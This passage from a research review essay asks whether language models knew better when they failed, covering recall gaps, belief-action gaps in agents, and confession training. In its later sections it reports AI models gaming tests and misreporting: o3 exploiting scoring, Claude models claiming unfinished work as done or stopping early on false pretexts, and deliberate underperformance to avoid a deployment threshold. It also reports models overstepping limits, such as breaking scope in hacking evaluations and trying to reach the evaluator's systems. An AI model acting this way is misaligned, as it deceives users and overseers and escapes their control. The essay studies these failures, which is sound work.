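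The researchers then replaced a single hidden state in the first copy, just before the answer, with the one that the successful wording produces. Accuracy on the failing wording rose from 0% to 96.3%. Using a state from a question about a different country raised it nearly as much, to 95.1%. Because that state could not have contained the right capital, the capital must have been stored in the model's weights.

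This is a very clear experimental case of inaccessible knowledge. The model could give the capital in response to one request but not another, and nothing in its training could have taught it to fail to give capitals when a request used a colon. The first copy still scored 0% after four times as much training on the statements. Larger models have been trained on many more ways of asking, and Jang and colleagues expect the effect to vary with size and earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, answered 60% of the same requests without help.

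Large models have a milder form of the problem with real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. The definitions account for part of this difference, because a model needed to succeed at only one of two tasks to show encoding, but had to answer all four questions correctly to show knowledge. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall without it.

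### Recognition before generation

Davidson and colleagues, who classify factual gaps separately from other gaps, tracked both abilities during training. They invented 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and fine-tuned models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences alone. They used two models from each family, one with 3 to 4 billion weights and one with 11 to 14 billion.

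After every pass through the text, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They asked for each judgment in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not score well by habitually replying "true". The models could reason before they answered.

All eight models learned to recognize facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could recognize facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. More training passes usually closed this gap, and closed it faster in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text, did not reveal the gap because it could fall steadily throughout.

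Recognition also lasted longer. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and then leveled off. Recognition stayed higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. The comparison slightly overstates recognition, because guessing alone scores 50% on the recognition test.

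The models may have recognized a familiar pair of words rather than a fact. To test whether they would reject wrong answers, Davidson and colleagues paired the invented drug with a real disease such as malaria, because a pairing of two invented things has no clear right answer. But a model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria because of what it learned about malaria, and accept it for Axzazari because it has seen those two words together. A harder test would have offered the model another invented drug from the same training text.

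### After a fact changes

The researchers next rewrote all ten sentences about a fact to give a different answer, and trained the models on the new version. When asked an open question, the models now gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to judge the answers, they confirmed the new one but still confirmed the old one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong, so the models were not specifically trained to reject it.

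Suppose a model first learned that Ruth Marsh wrote *The Salt Ledger*, and later, from a batch of faulty text, that Edwin Hale did. It might answer "Hale" and then agree that Marsh wrote the book. A researcher who asked only about Marsh would conclude that the model had known better. One who also asked about Hale would get a second yes, and would realize that the model had no settled judgment for its answer to contradict. (For some of the invented facts a double yes is not strictly a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures.)

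### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outsiders can't control what commercial models are trained on, so to test GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, Davidson and colleagues chose facts that get very different amounts of press coverage. They used closing values of the S&P 500, scores of NBA games and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, a model had to state the value, judge whether the right value was correct, and do the same for an altered value. The altered index values were off by up to 2% and the altered scores by up to ten points.

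The results resembled those of the training experiments. The models could neither state nor recognize values for the oldest and least covered events. With more coverage they could recognize values but not state them, and with the most coverage they could do both. Share prices reached that last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

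This fits the idea that recognition needs less exposure than generation, but it is weaker evidence than the training experiments. The researchers inferred how much coverage an event had from its subject and year instead of counting mentions. Judging also required less knowledge, because a model that remembers only who won can reject some altered scores. Several models often declined to state lottery numbers, which lowered their generation scores, but none declined to judge.

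The next table averages the three subjects. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Stated the right value | Accepted the right value | Rejected an altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 | medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
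| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |

Davidson and colleagues compared a little reasoning with somewhat more and found no improvement in generation. Calderon and colleagues found large gains, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning. The two studies also tested different kinds of facts. Someone trying to recall which band first played at a certain club can think of bands from that city, but has little to reason from when trying to recall a basketball score.

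### Too little exposure, or the wrong kind

A gap between recognizing an answer and producing it can thus arise simply because a model has not seen a fact often enough. A model that recognized "Hoibalbali" but could not yet name it does not seem to have been disregarding anything it knew. It was trained on plain statements of these facts, with no reward for evasion, and it was free to reason. It also could not have drafted several answers and picked out the right one, because nobody would guess that name.

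But exposure can't be the whole explanation. More of the same text did not help Allen-Zhu and Li's models or the first of Jang and colleagues' two copies. They needed text with different wording or a different order.

These experiments also show only that a gap can arise without the model disregarding what it knows. Too little exposure becomes a less likely explanation as a fact becomes more familiar. Davidson and colleagues cite Yuda Song and colleagues (2025), who found no gap when they tested Qwen2 on Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions. They suggest that the model had seen these facts often enough for generation to catch up. If a model recognizes the answer to a very familiar question but still gives a wrong one, too little exposure is an unlikely explanation. The order of the training text might still explain the error, or the model might have disregarded what it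 knew.

### What a yes is worth

The models that confirmed both the old and the new answer show that a yes alone is weak evidence of knowledge. This also applies to real facts. Only one song can hold a given place in the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart, but GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to reject another song from the top ten than one that had held the place a week earlier or later.

Accepting a right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge when the model also accepts many wrong ones. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of right values and 57% of altered ones. If half the values it is shown are right, the ones it accepts are right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its acceptance is much stronger evidence. For the OpenAI models, extra reasoning mainly made them more likely to say yes.

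Requiring a choice between the two answers would keep a habit of agreeing from affecting the result. Davidson and colleagues do not report which answer their retrained models would have chosen. A consistent preference for the old answer would be much better evidence that the models still held it to be true. Even a forced choice can mislead, as it did with the models that could name Uriah Hawthorne in response to an open-ended question but could not pick him from a list.

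### From single facts to reasoning, code and conduct

A model that has never stored the name of an invented drug cannot work it out, but in most reasoning problems the prompt contains what the model needs. Davidson and colleagues note that reasoning seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples, so exposures cannot be counted and compared with success. Failures on reversed problems also have causes other than missing knowledge. *ReverseMath* (2026) tested models on reversed mathematics problems and traced some failures to the reversed problems being harder and others to a bias toward the original answer.

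Being able to recall a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can build on it, either. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), researchers taught models arbitrary labels for answers the models already knew. For example, they taught a model to label Paris "crab", which stood for Europe, and then tested whether it would also label Munich "crab". The result depended less on whether the model could recall the original facts than on how easily a linear method could read the relation, such as which continent a city is in, from the model's hidden states.

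Code falls somewhere in between. A model may have seen a library function's name in only one kind of context and fail to produce it in another, as with the capitals. But whether a loop stops one step too early can be worked out from the program itself, so it matters little whether the model has seen that program before.

Of these experiments, another by Berglund and colleagues comes closest to testing conduct. They trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. When the instructions gave the question before the answer, the models gave the required answer to over 80% of the test questions. When the answer came first, they did so for less than 7%, which was probably chance. A model can therefore learn the text of a rule in training and fail to follow it because the situation doesn't lead it to recall the rule. That might excuse a model that breaks a rule it met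 only in training. It is a much weaker excuse for an agent whose prompt contains the rule, because the agent doesn't have to recall it and models easily reverse a statement that is in their prompt.

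## Agents that act against what they say is right

Agents act against their own correct judgments even in simple games where they gain nothing by it. This is a reason to doubt what looks like the best evidence that a model knew better, namely an agent breaking a rule that is in its prompt and that it can state correctly.

### A correct calculation and the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game called a multi-armed bandit. The player faces several buttons, each with its own unknown average payout, and tries to collect as much as possible in 50 presses. Always pressing the best button so far risks missing a better one. A standard method called UCB therefore gives each button the score

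$$\text{average payout so far} + \text{bonus}$$

and picks the highest. The bonus is larger for buttons that the player has pressed less often, and buttons that the player has never pressed come first.

The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The correct button had the highest score in 87% of its calculations. But after a correct calculation, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it made a "greedy" choice instead, picking the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

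The model wrote the scores just before it acted, and the prompt told it to follow them, which suggests that it disregarded something it knew. But the researchers counted a calculation as correct if the right button came out best on the model's scores, whether or not the model ever wrote that this button was best. The model may have listed the scores without drawing that conclusion.

Under these definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the best one only if the model hasn't tried the best button, so most of the gap is a failure to try new buttons. When the researchers had the model start by trying every button, its results came close to UCB's, so it could evidently act on what it knew about buttons it had pressed. A plausible explanation is that the model has a habit of repeating choices that have given payouts, and that this habit is strong enough to override a calculation it made a few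 lines earlier. Training can weaken the habit. The smallest Gemma model tried more of the buttons after the researchers trained it on its own reasoning and rewarded it for payouts.

### Moves that don't follow from beliefs

Two studies from October 2026 look more closely at where such failures arise. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move around a nine-by-nine map drawn in text. It had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated from its hidden states where it took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Another method inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The researchers define the belief-action gap as

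$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(s,a)].$$

Here $a$ is the move the model made, $V(s,a)$ is the inferred value of the position it leads to from state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that are possible according to the probes. If the best move is worth 2.0 on average and the model's move is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

Across 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. But the probes' accuracy at identifying the agent's exact square fell from 35% to 13% after the reasoning, on states they had not been trained on. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

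That measurement is shaky. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% with it, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. A vaguer belief also tends to shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over more possible positions makes the moves look more alike. A measure that compares the model's move with the best move in each possible position fell much less, from 0.68 to 0.58.

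Other parts of the study don't rely on the inferred values. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to track how its preferred move changed. For some decisions, they also asked it six questions about its current situation in separate runs. Its preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it still answered all six questions correctly. In three cases chosen as illustrations, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate run, that the way was blocked.

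The written reasoning strongly affected the move. When the researchers added a sentence endorsing the model's second choice, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its original move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases. Steering the hidden states toward a chosen move worked no better than a random push (3.6% each), but the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction, which is a possibility whenever steering fails.

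The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text also included an explicit choice, the preference almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence near the end of a model's reasoning may therefore describe a choice that was already stable.

### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examined whether agents choose badly because they misread their situation. They collected 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service, web browsing and coding. For each one, they asked a model what to do next and, separately, asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. Seventeen of the models pick from a list of actions in a single pass, without writing any reasoning.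 For comparison, the study also included GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before choosing.

For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. These percentages are high mostly because the models rarely misread anything. The table shows three of the six.

| | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations with every fact right | 83% | 89% | 94% |
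| Share of wrong actions that fell in those situations | 73% | 81% | 85% |
| Wrong actions when every fact was right | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| Wrong actions when some fact was wrong | 38% | 32% | 30% |

GPT-6.1 Sol read 94% of situations correctly, so if misreading had no effect on its actions, 94% of its wrong actions would have followed a correct reading. The actual share was 85%, and the model was almost three times as likely to act wrongly after misreading a fact as after reading the situation correctly. Better models make a larger share of their errors after correct reading, largely because they read more situations correctly.

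Some of these actions were also wrongly scored as errors. In the three simulators, the researchers could work out every best action exactly. When GPT-6.1 Sol had the facts right but its action was marked wrong, the action was just as good as the expected one 34% of the time in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third. In customer service, GPT-6.1 Sol often checked with the customer again before making a change, and the scoring counted this caution as a mistake.

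Real mistakes remain, and they have several causes. Li and colleagues tested whether models fail to combine facts they know by writing 1,200 situations in which an ordered list of rules determined the right action. JEV, a commercial single-pass model, answered nearly all the questions about the relevant facts correctly. It chose the right action every time when the prompt gave only a list of the facts, but 79% of the time when it had to find them in a record of events. In some errors it skipped a rule that applied, and in others it followed a true but irrelevant fact.

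Adding JEV's own earlier answers to the prompt raised its accuracy to 97%, and an ordinary program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%. So JEV could supply each fact but could not reliably collect and combine them in one pass. This failure resembles those on the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied, and it is consistent with JEV having knowledge it could not access. GPT-6.1 Sol, which could reason before answering, made only 86 errors on the same situations, and most of those did involve a misread fact.

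The remedy did little in most of the original situations, where giving a model its own answers usually raised accuracy by only a few points. On a set of 644 household situations, giving JEV the correct facts raised its accuracy by 5 points, while giving it both the facts and the next subgoal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16. Its problem there was mostly planning. Even so, in 37% of its errors, JEV correctly answered separate questions about the facts and the subgoal, then chose an action that did not fit those answers.

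The gap between the models' answers and their actions was largest for customer-service rules. The researchers changed one field in a record so that company policy required a different action. Four strong single-pass models answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but they switched to a different action in only 22% to 57% of cases. The models had no room to write out how the new fact affected the decision and no evident reason to ignore the policy, though a manager might suspect a human clerk who did this of ignoring it.

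### Cheating on tests

Cheating differs from other failures because it can raise a model's score. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and a model trained to get high scores may learn to do it. In June 2025, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which focuses on o3, then a new OpenAI model. For example, when asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that took the answer the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the measurement of its speed.

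METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said its conduct was fine. These approvals make the ten answers more informative, because they show that o3 did not simply say no to every suspicious-sounding question. It would help to know whether o3 also approves of honest solutions to the same task. The approvals also limit what METR can claim, since a model that approves of a hack when asked gives no sign that it knew better.

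METR then tried to prevent the hacking on one task by changing the prompt. It told o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. These instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs, although METR expected it to notice the story was contrived.

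METR concludes that these models understand what users want but seem misaligned with it. It contrasts them with an older program that exploited the scoring in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played. METR knows of only one comparable hack among the people who tried its tasks, although they were paid for good scores. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

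The problem has continued since the o3 result. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The rate was high enough that METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

### Rules in a hacking exercise

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers tests in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network. The model has to hack the network, but only within a stated scope. AISI counted an action as cheating if it fell outside that scope or broke an explicit rule, such as by searching for published solutions or attacking a system that was not the target.

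Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. One test was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and treats the resulting counts as minimums.

When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted it but described it as allowed. AISI suggests that some of these cases may be misunderstandings. A model whose task is to break into a system may well be unsure which systems it is allowed to break into. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive.

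AISI also read what the models wrote before they acted. Often the models had written nothing about the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating, then either held back or went ahead. The cases where it went ahead are rare evidence that later questioning cannot provide, because the model raised the issue by itself while it could still have chosen differently.

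### Paying a model to confess

A model may also have an incentive to hide what it did, which makes its later answers hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a user, researchers asked it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and name any doubts. During training, a separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty. The score didn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated could admit it without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

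The reward model for confessions can also make mistakes. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training should still favor honest confessions. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, so training favors the hack. The reward model might also accept a false confession half the time. But a model that has hacked a test can easily point to the hack, so the reward model may accept a true confession 90% of the time, and training will then favor the true one.

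OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. Users asked for texts with sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to label its sentences with the required word counts whether or not those counts were right. The judge got worse at spotting wrong counts as training went on. Yet the same judge also scored the model's confessions, and these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

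Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the trained model broke an instruction and did not confess 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all the tests, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction. That share would be about 9% if the model did so in half the tests and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that models were more likely to fail to confess after confusion than after intentional misconduct. So when a model breaks an instruction and does not confess, even though confessing carries no penalty, it probably still has not recognized the violation, and there is little reason to think it did earlier.

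A model may confess to something that it recognized only when the request for a confession made it check. In one test, the prompt warned that the model would not be deployed if it scored too high, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. After further training, the model did worse at confessing to this. Barak and colleagues found that most of the missed cases were borderline ones in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid the threshold. Anyone reading the transcript could find the wrong answers, but might not find the reason for them.

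### Before, during and after the act

A model that condemns its action afterwards meets the part of OpenAI's test for intent misalignment that concerns what a model can tell. But the model may have formed that judgment only after it acted. The same is true of any verdict given after a failure, including confessions and o3's ten answers.

What a model writes while acting can show whether it understood what it was doing. When o3 wrote the program that took a ready-made answer, it explained in the code comments that the program would skip the real work if it could find that answer, so the shortcut was not an accident. METR checked a sample of o3's private reasoning with OpenAI's help and found that o3 was equally open there. But a programmer who has found a permitted shortcut might write much the same comments. o3's comments show that it knew how its program worked, but we still need METR's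 later question to show that o3 could tell the user didn't want the shortcut.

A model's reasoning before it acts is better evidence, if it reaches a conclusion. A model may consider whether a step would be cheating and wrongly decide that it wouldn't be, in which case it acted on a mistake about the rule. It knew better only if it concluded that the step was forbidden, or probably forbidden, and took it anyway. AISI's finding that models considered the question and went ahead could describe either case, unless the text shows what the models concluded.

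In OpenAI's experiment with word counts, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. Before writing it, the model noted that exact counts were hard and that it would have to approximate. It then labeled the sentences "12" and "18" as if it had counted them, and later confessed that the counts were wrong. When it added the labels, the model knew that it could not be sure they were accurate, though not that any particular one was wrong, and it could easily have left them out.

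Okcu and colleagues found that changing a sentence in a model's written reasoning often changed its action, at least in a small model on a simple map. This weakens the objection that written reasoning only accompanies the real computation. The experiments also suggest caution, because if a model's choice settles long before it appears in the text, the model may write that a step is against the rules only when the choice is already hard to change. It could still have acted on the remark, which came before the act, but we should not assume that it weighed the rule and then decided.

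The absence of such reasoning shows much less. AISI notes that Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much it reasons and rarely wrote anything before the particular action that counted as cheating. METR warns that if developers penalize models for hacks that a monitor detects, the models may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning. If a trace doesn't mention the rule, the model may never have considered it, or training may have taught the model not to mention it.

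### Giving another model the same transcript

If an agent is told not to look up solutions and then looks one up, anyone who reads the transcript can see that it broke a rule. A model that confesses to this may be doing what any reader could do. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model has an advantage over an outside reader because it can use attention to draw on the hidden states it computed while acting, including anything it never wrote down. They leave open how much this helps, and ask whether models confess more accurately when the transcript is their own than when it is another model's.

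Having a second model judge the same transcript would help to show whether a confession reflects what the first model knew when it acted. If the second model identifies the violation just as well, the confession could have come from reading the transcript alone, so it is weak evidence of what the first model knew. If the first model reliably reports things that the second cannot find, such as a doubt it never expressed, the confession probably draws on something other than the text.

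The second model should be different from the first, because a copy reading the same text computes much the same hidden states, as in Song's comparison of reviews, and would have nearly the same advantage. But a different model may be a better or worse judge in general, and one model's violations may be easier to spot than another's. A fair test would therefore have each of two models judge both sets of transcripts. The figures in this table are invented.

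| | Violations by model A | Violations by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A identifies | 90% | 70% |
| Model B identifies | 80% | 80% |

The two models average 85% on their own transcripts and 75% on each other's. Each model and each set of transcripts counts once in both averages, so differences in skill and difficulty cancel out, and the remaining 10 points are the advantage models have in judging their own conduct. The researchers would also have to include transcripts without violations, because a model might be more willing to accuse itself than the other model.

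Even a clear advantage would leave some doubt, because a model might follow its own style of reasoning more easily than another's without having any record of an earlier judgment. A model that knew better may also fail to outperform an outsider when the violation is obvious from the text, because both will find it. The comparison is most informative for facts that the transcript doesn't reveal. The researcher then has to establish those facts in some other way, such as by planting a hint whose influence they can measure.

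Ryan Greenblatt raises the same doubt about a case from everyday use. His April 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 stopped work early and blamed time constraints that did not exist. When questioned, it replied that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt thinks the model probably has too little insight into itself for this answer to mean much more than another AI's reading of the transcript would.

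Greenblatt found that separate copies of the model used as reviewers gave a mostly accurate picture, but that the first model sometimes convinced them with misleading summaries, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. A second model may therefore miss a violation because the first described it favorably, and a researcher might then wrongly attribute the first model's confession to special access. Showing the second model only the actions and their results would reduce this problem.

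### Misalignment or misunderstanding

Greenblatt argues that current models are misaligned in an everyday sense because they oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. Greenblatt bases this mainly on their own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks with results that are hard to check. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had completed all its instructions, it usually said at once that it had not. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages and reported that the job was done. When asked later, it readily described the failure.

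That case is stronger evidence than a confession about a subtle flaw. When the model reported success, its context already contained error messages clearly showing that the script had failed, so it needed little further reasoning to report honestly. Still, the model may have passed over the messages and understood them only when asked. Greenblatt writes that the quick admissions imply that the model "might know at some level", but finds it unclear whether that understanding was readily available to the model as it worked.

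Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded these models for work that looked successful, especially where graders could not check it well, and that this produced a mixture of habits and excuses rather than a coherent hidden goal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reaches a similar view of agents used inside AI companies. When tasks were hard, these agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. But METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

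The bandit and customer-service results show that a learned tendency can override a correct judgment even when the model has nothing to gain, and the transcript may look the same as when the model cheats for a better score. Most reward hacking differs because hacks and exaggerated reports consistently make the work look better. If agents merely failed to apply what they knew, their errors should lower their scores about as often as they raise them. The pattern suggests that training rewarded appearances, but it doesn't show that the model judged its conduct wrong each time.

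Misunderstanding can explain some of these cases. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that it had access to stored answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether it was cheating. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had banned, and METR could not tell whether they were trying to score better or had lost track of the instruction. METR also acknowledges that a model may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

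METR's results for o3, taken with the evidence below, show that clearer instructions help with some failures but barely reduce others, so unclear rules cannot be the main cause of all of them. In some simulated tests, deception rates are close to 0% when the instructions plainly forbid the conduct and close to 100% when they encourage it. In Greenblatt's experience, spelling out what counts as cheating often prevented the worst cases, such as presenting simulated results as real ones, but softer exaggeration continued, and Claude Opus 4.5 often ignored strong instructions not to stop early. Greenblatt also cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview hacked about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to.

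Breaking a rule also differs from getting a fact wrong because an agent that cannot solve a task can nearly always refrain from cheating and report that it failed. A model that cannot recall who wrote *The Salt Ledger* may be unable to give the right answer, however well it recognizes the name. This difference favors Greenblatt and METR, since incompetence at the task does not excuse the cheating. Incompetence could still be an excuse if the agent could not tell, while working, that the step was forbidden, so the timing of the judgment matters a great deal here.

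How many failures count as misalignment also depends on how broadly one defines the word. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* classifies coding agents as misaligned when they rewrite tests so that their code passes, since they could have left the tests alone. It also concedes that an agent sincerely trying to help may not understand what a person would take for granted, such as that certain files should stay where they are. A reader of the essay objected that if every departure from ideal behavior is misalignment, then so is every ordinary software bug, and the word no longer distinguishes failures in which a machine works against its user.

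METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, excluding tests designed to provoke misconduct. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR picked the incidents from published reports, company disclosures and its own tests because they were interesting or well described, so they cannot show how common such conduct is. Concealment does bear on what the agent knew, because an agent that hides a step from the user while it is still working has treated the step as something the user would object to, without first being asked about it.
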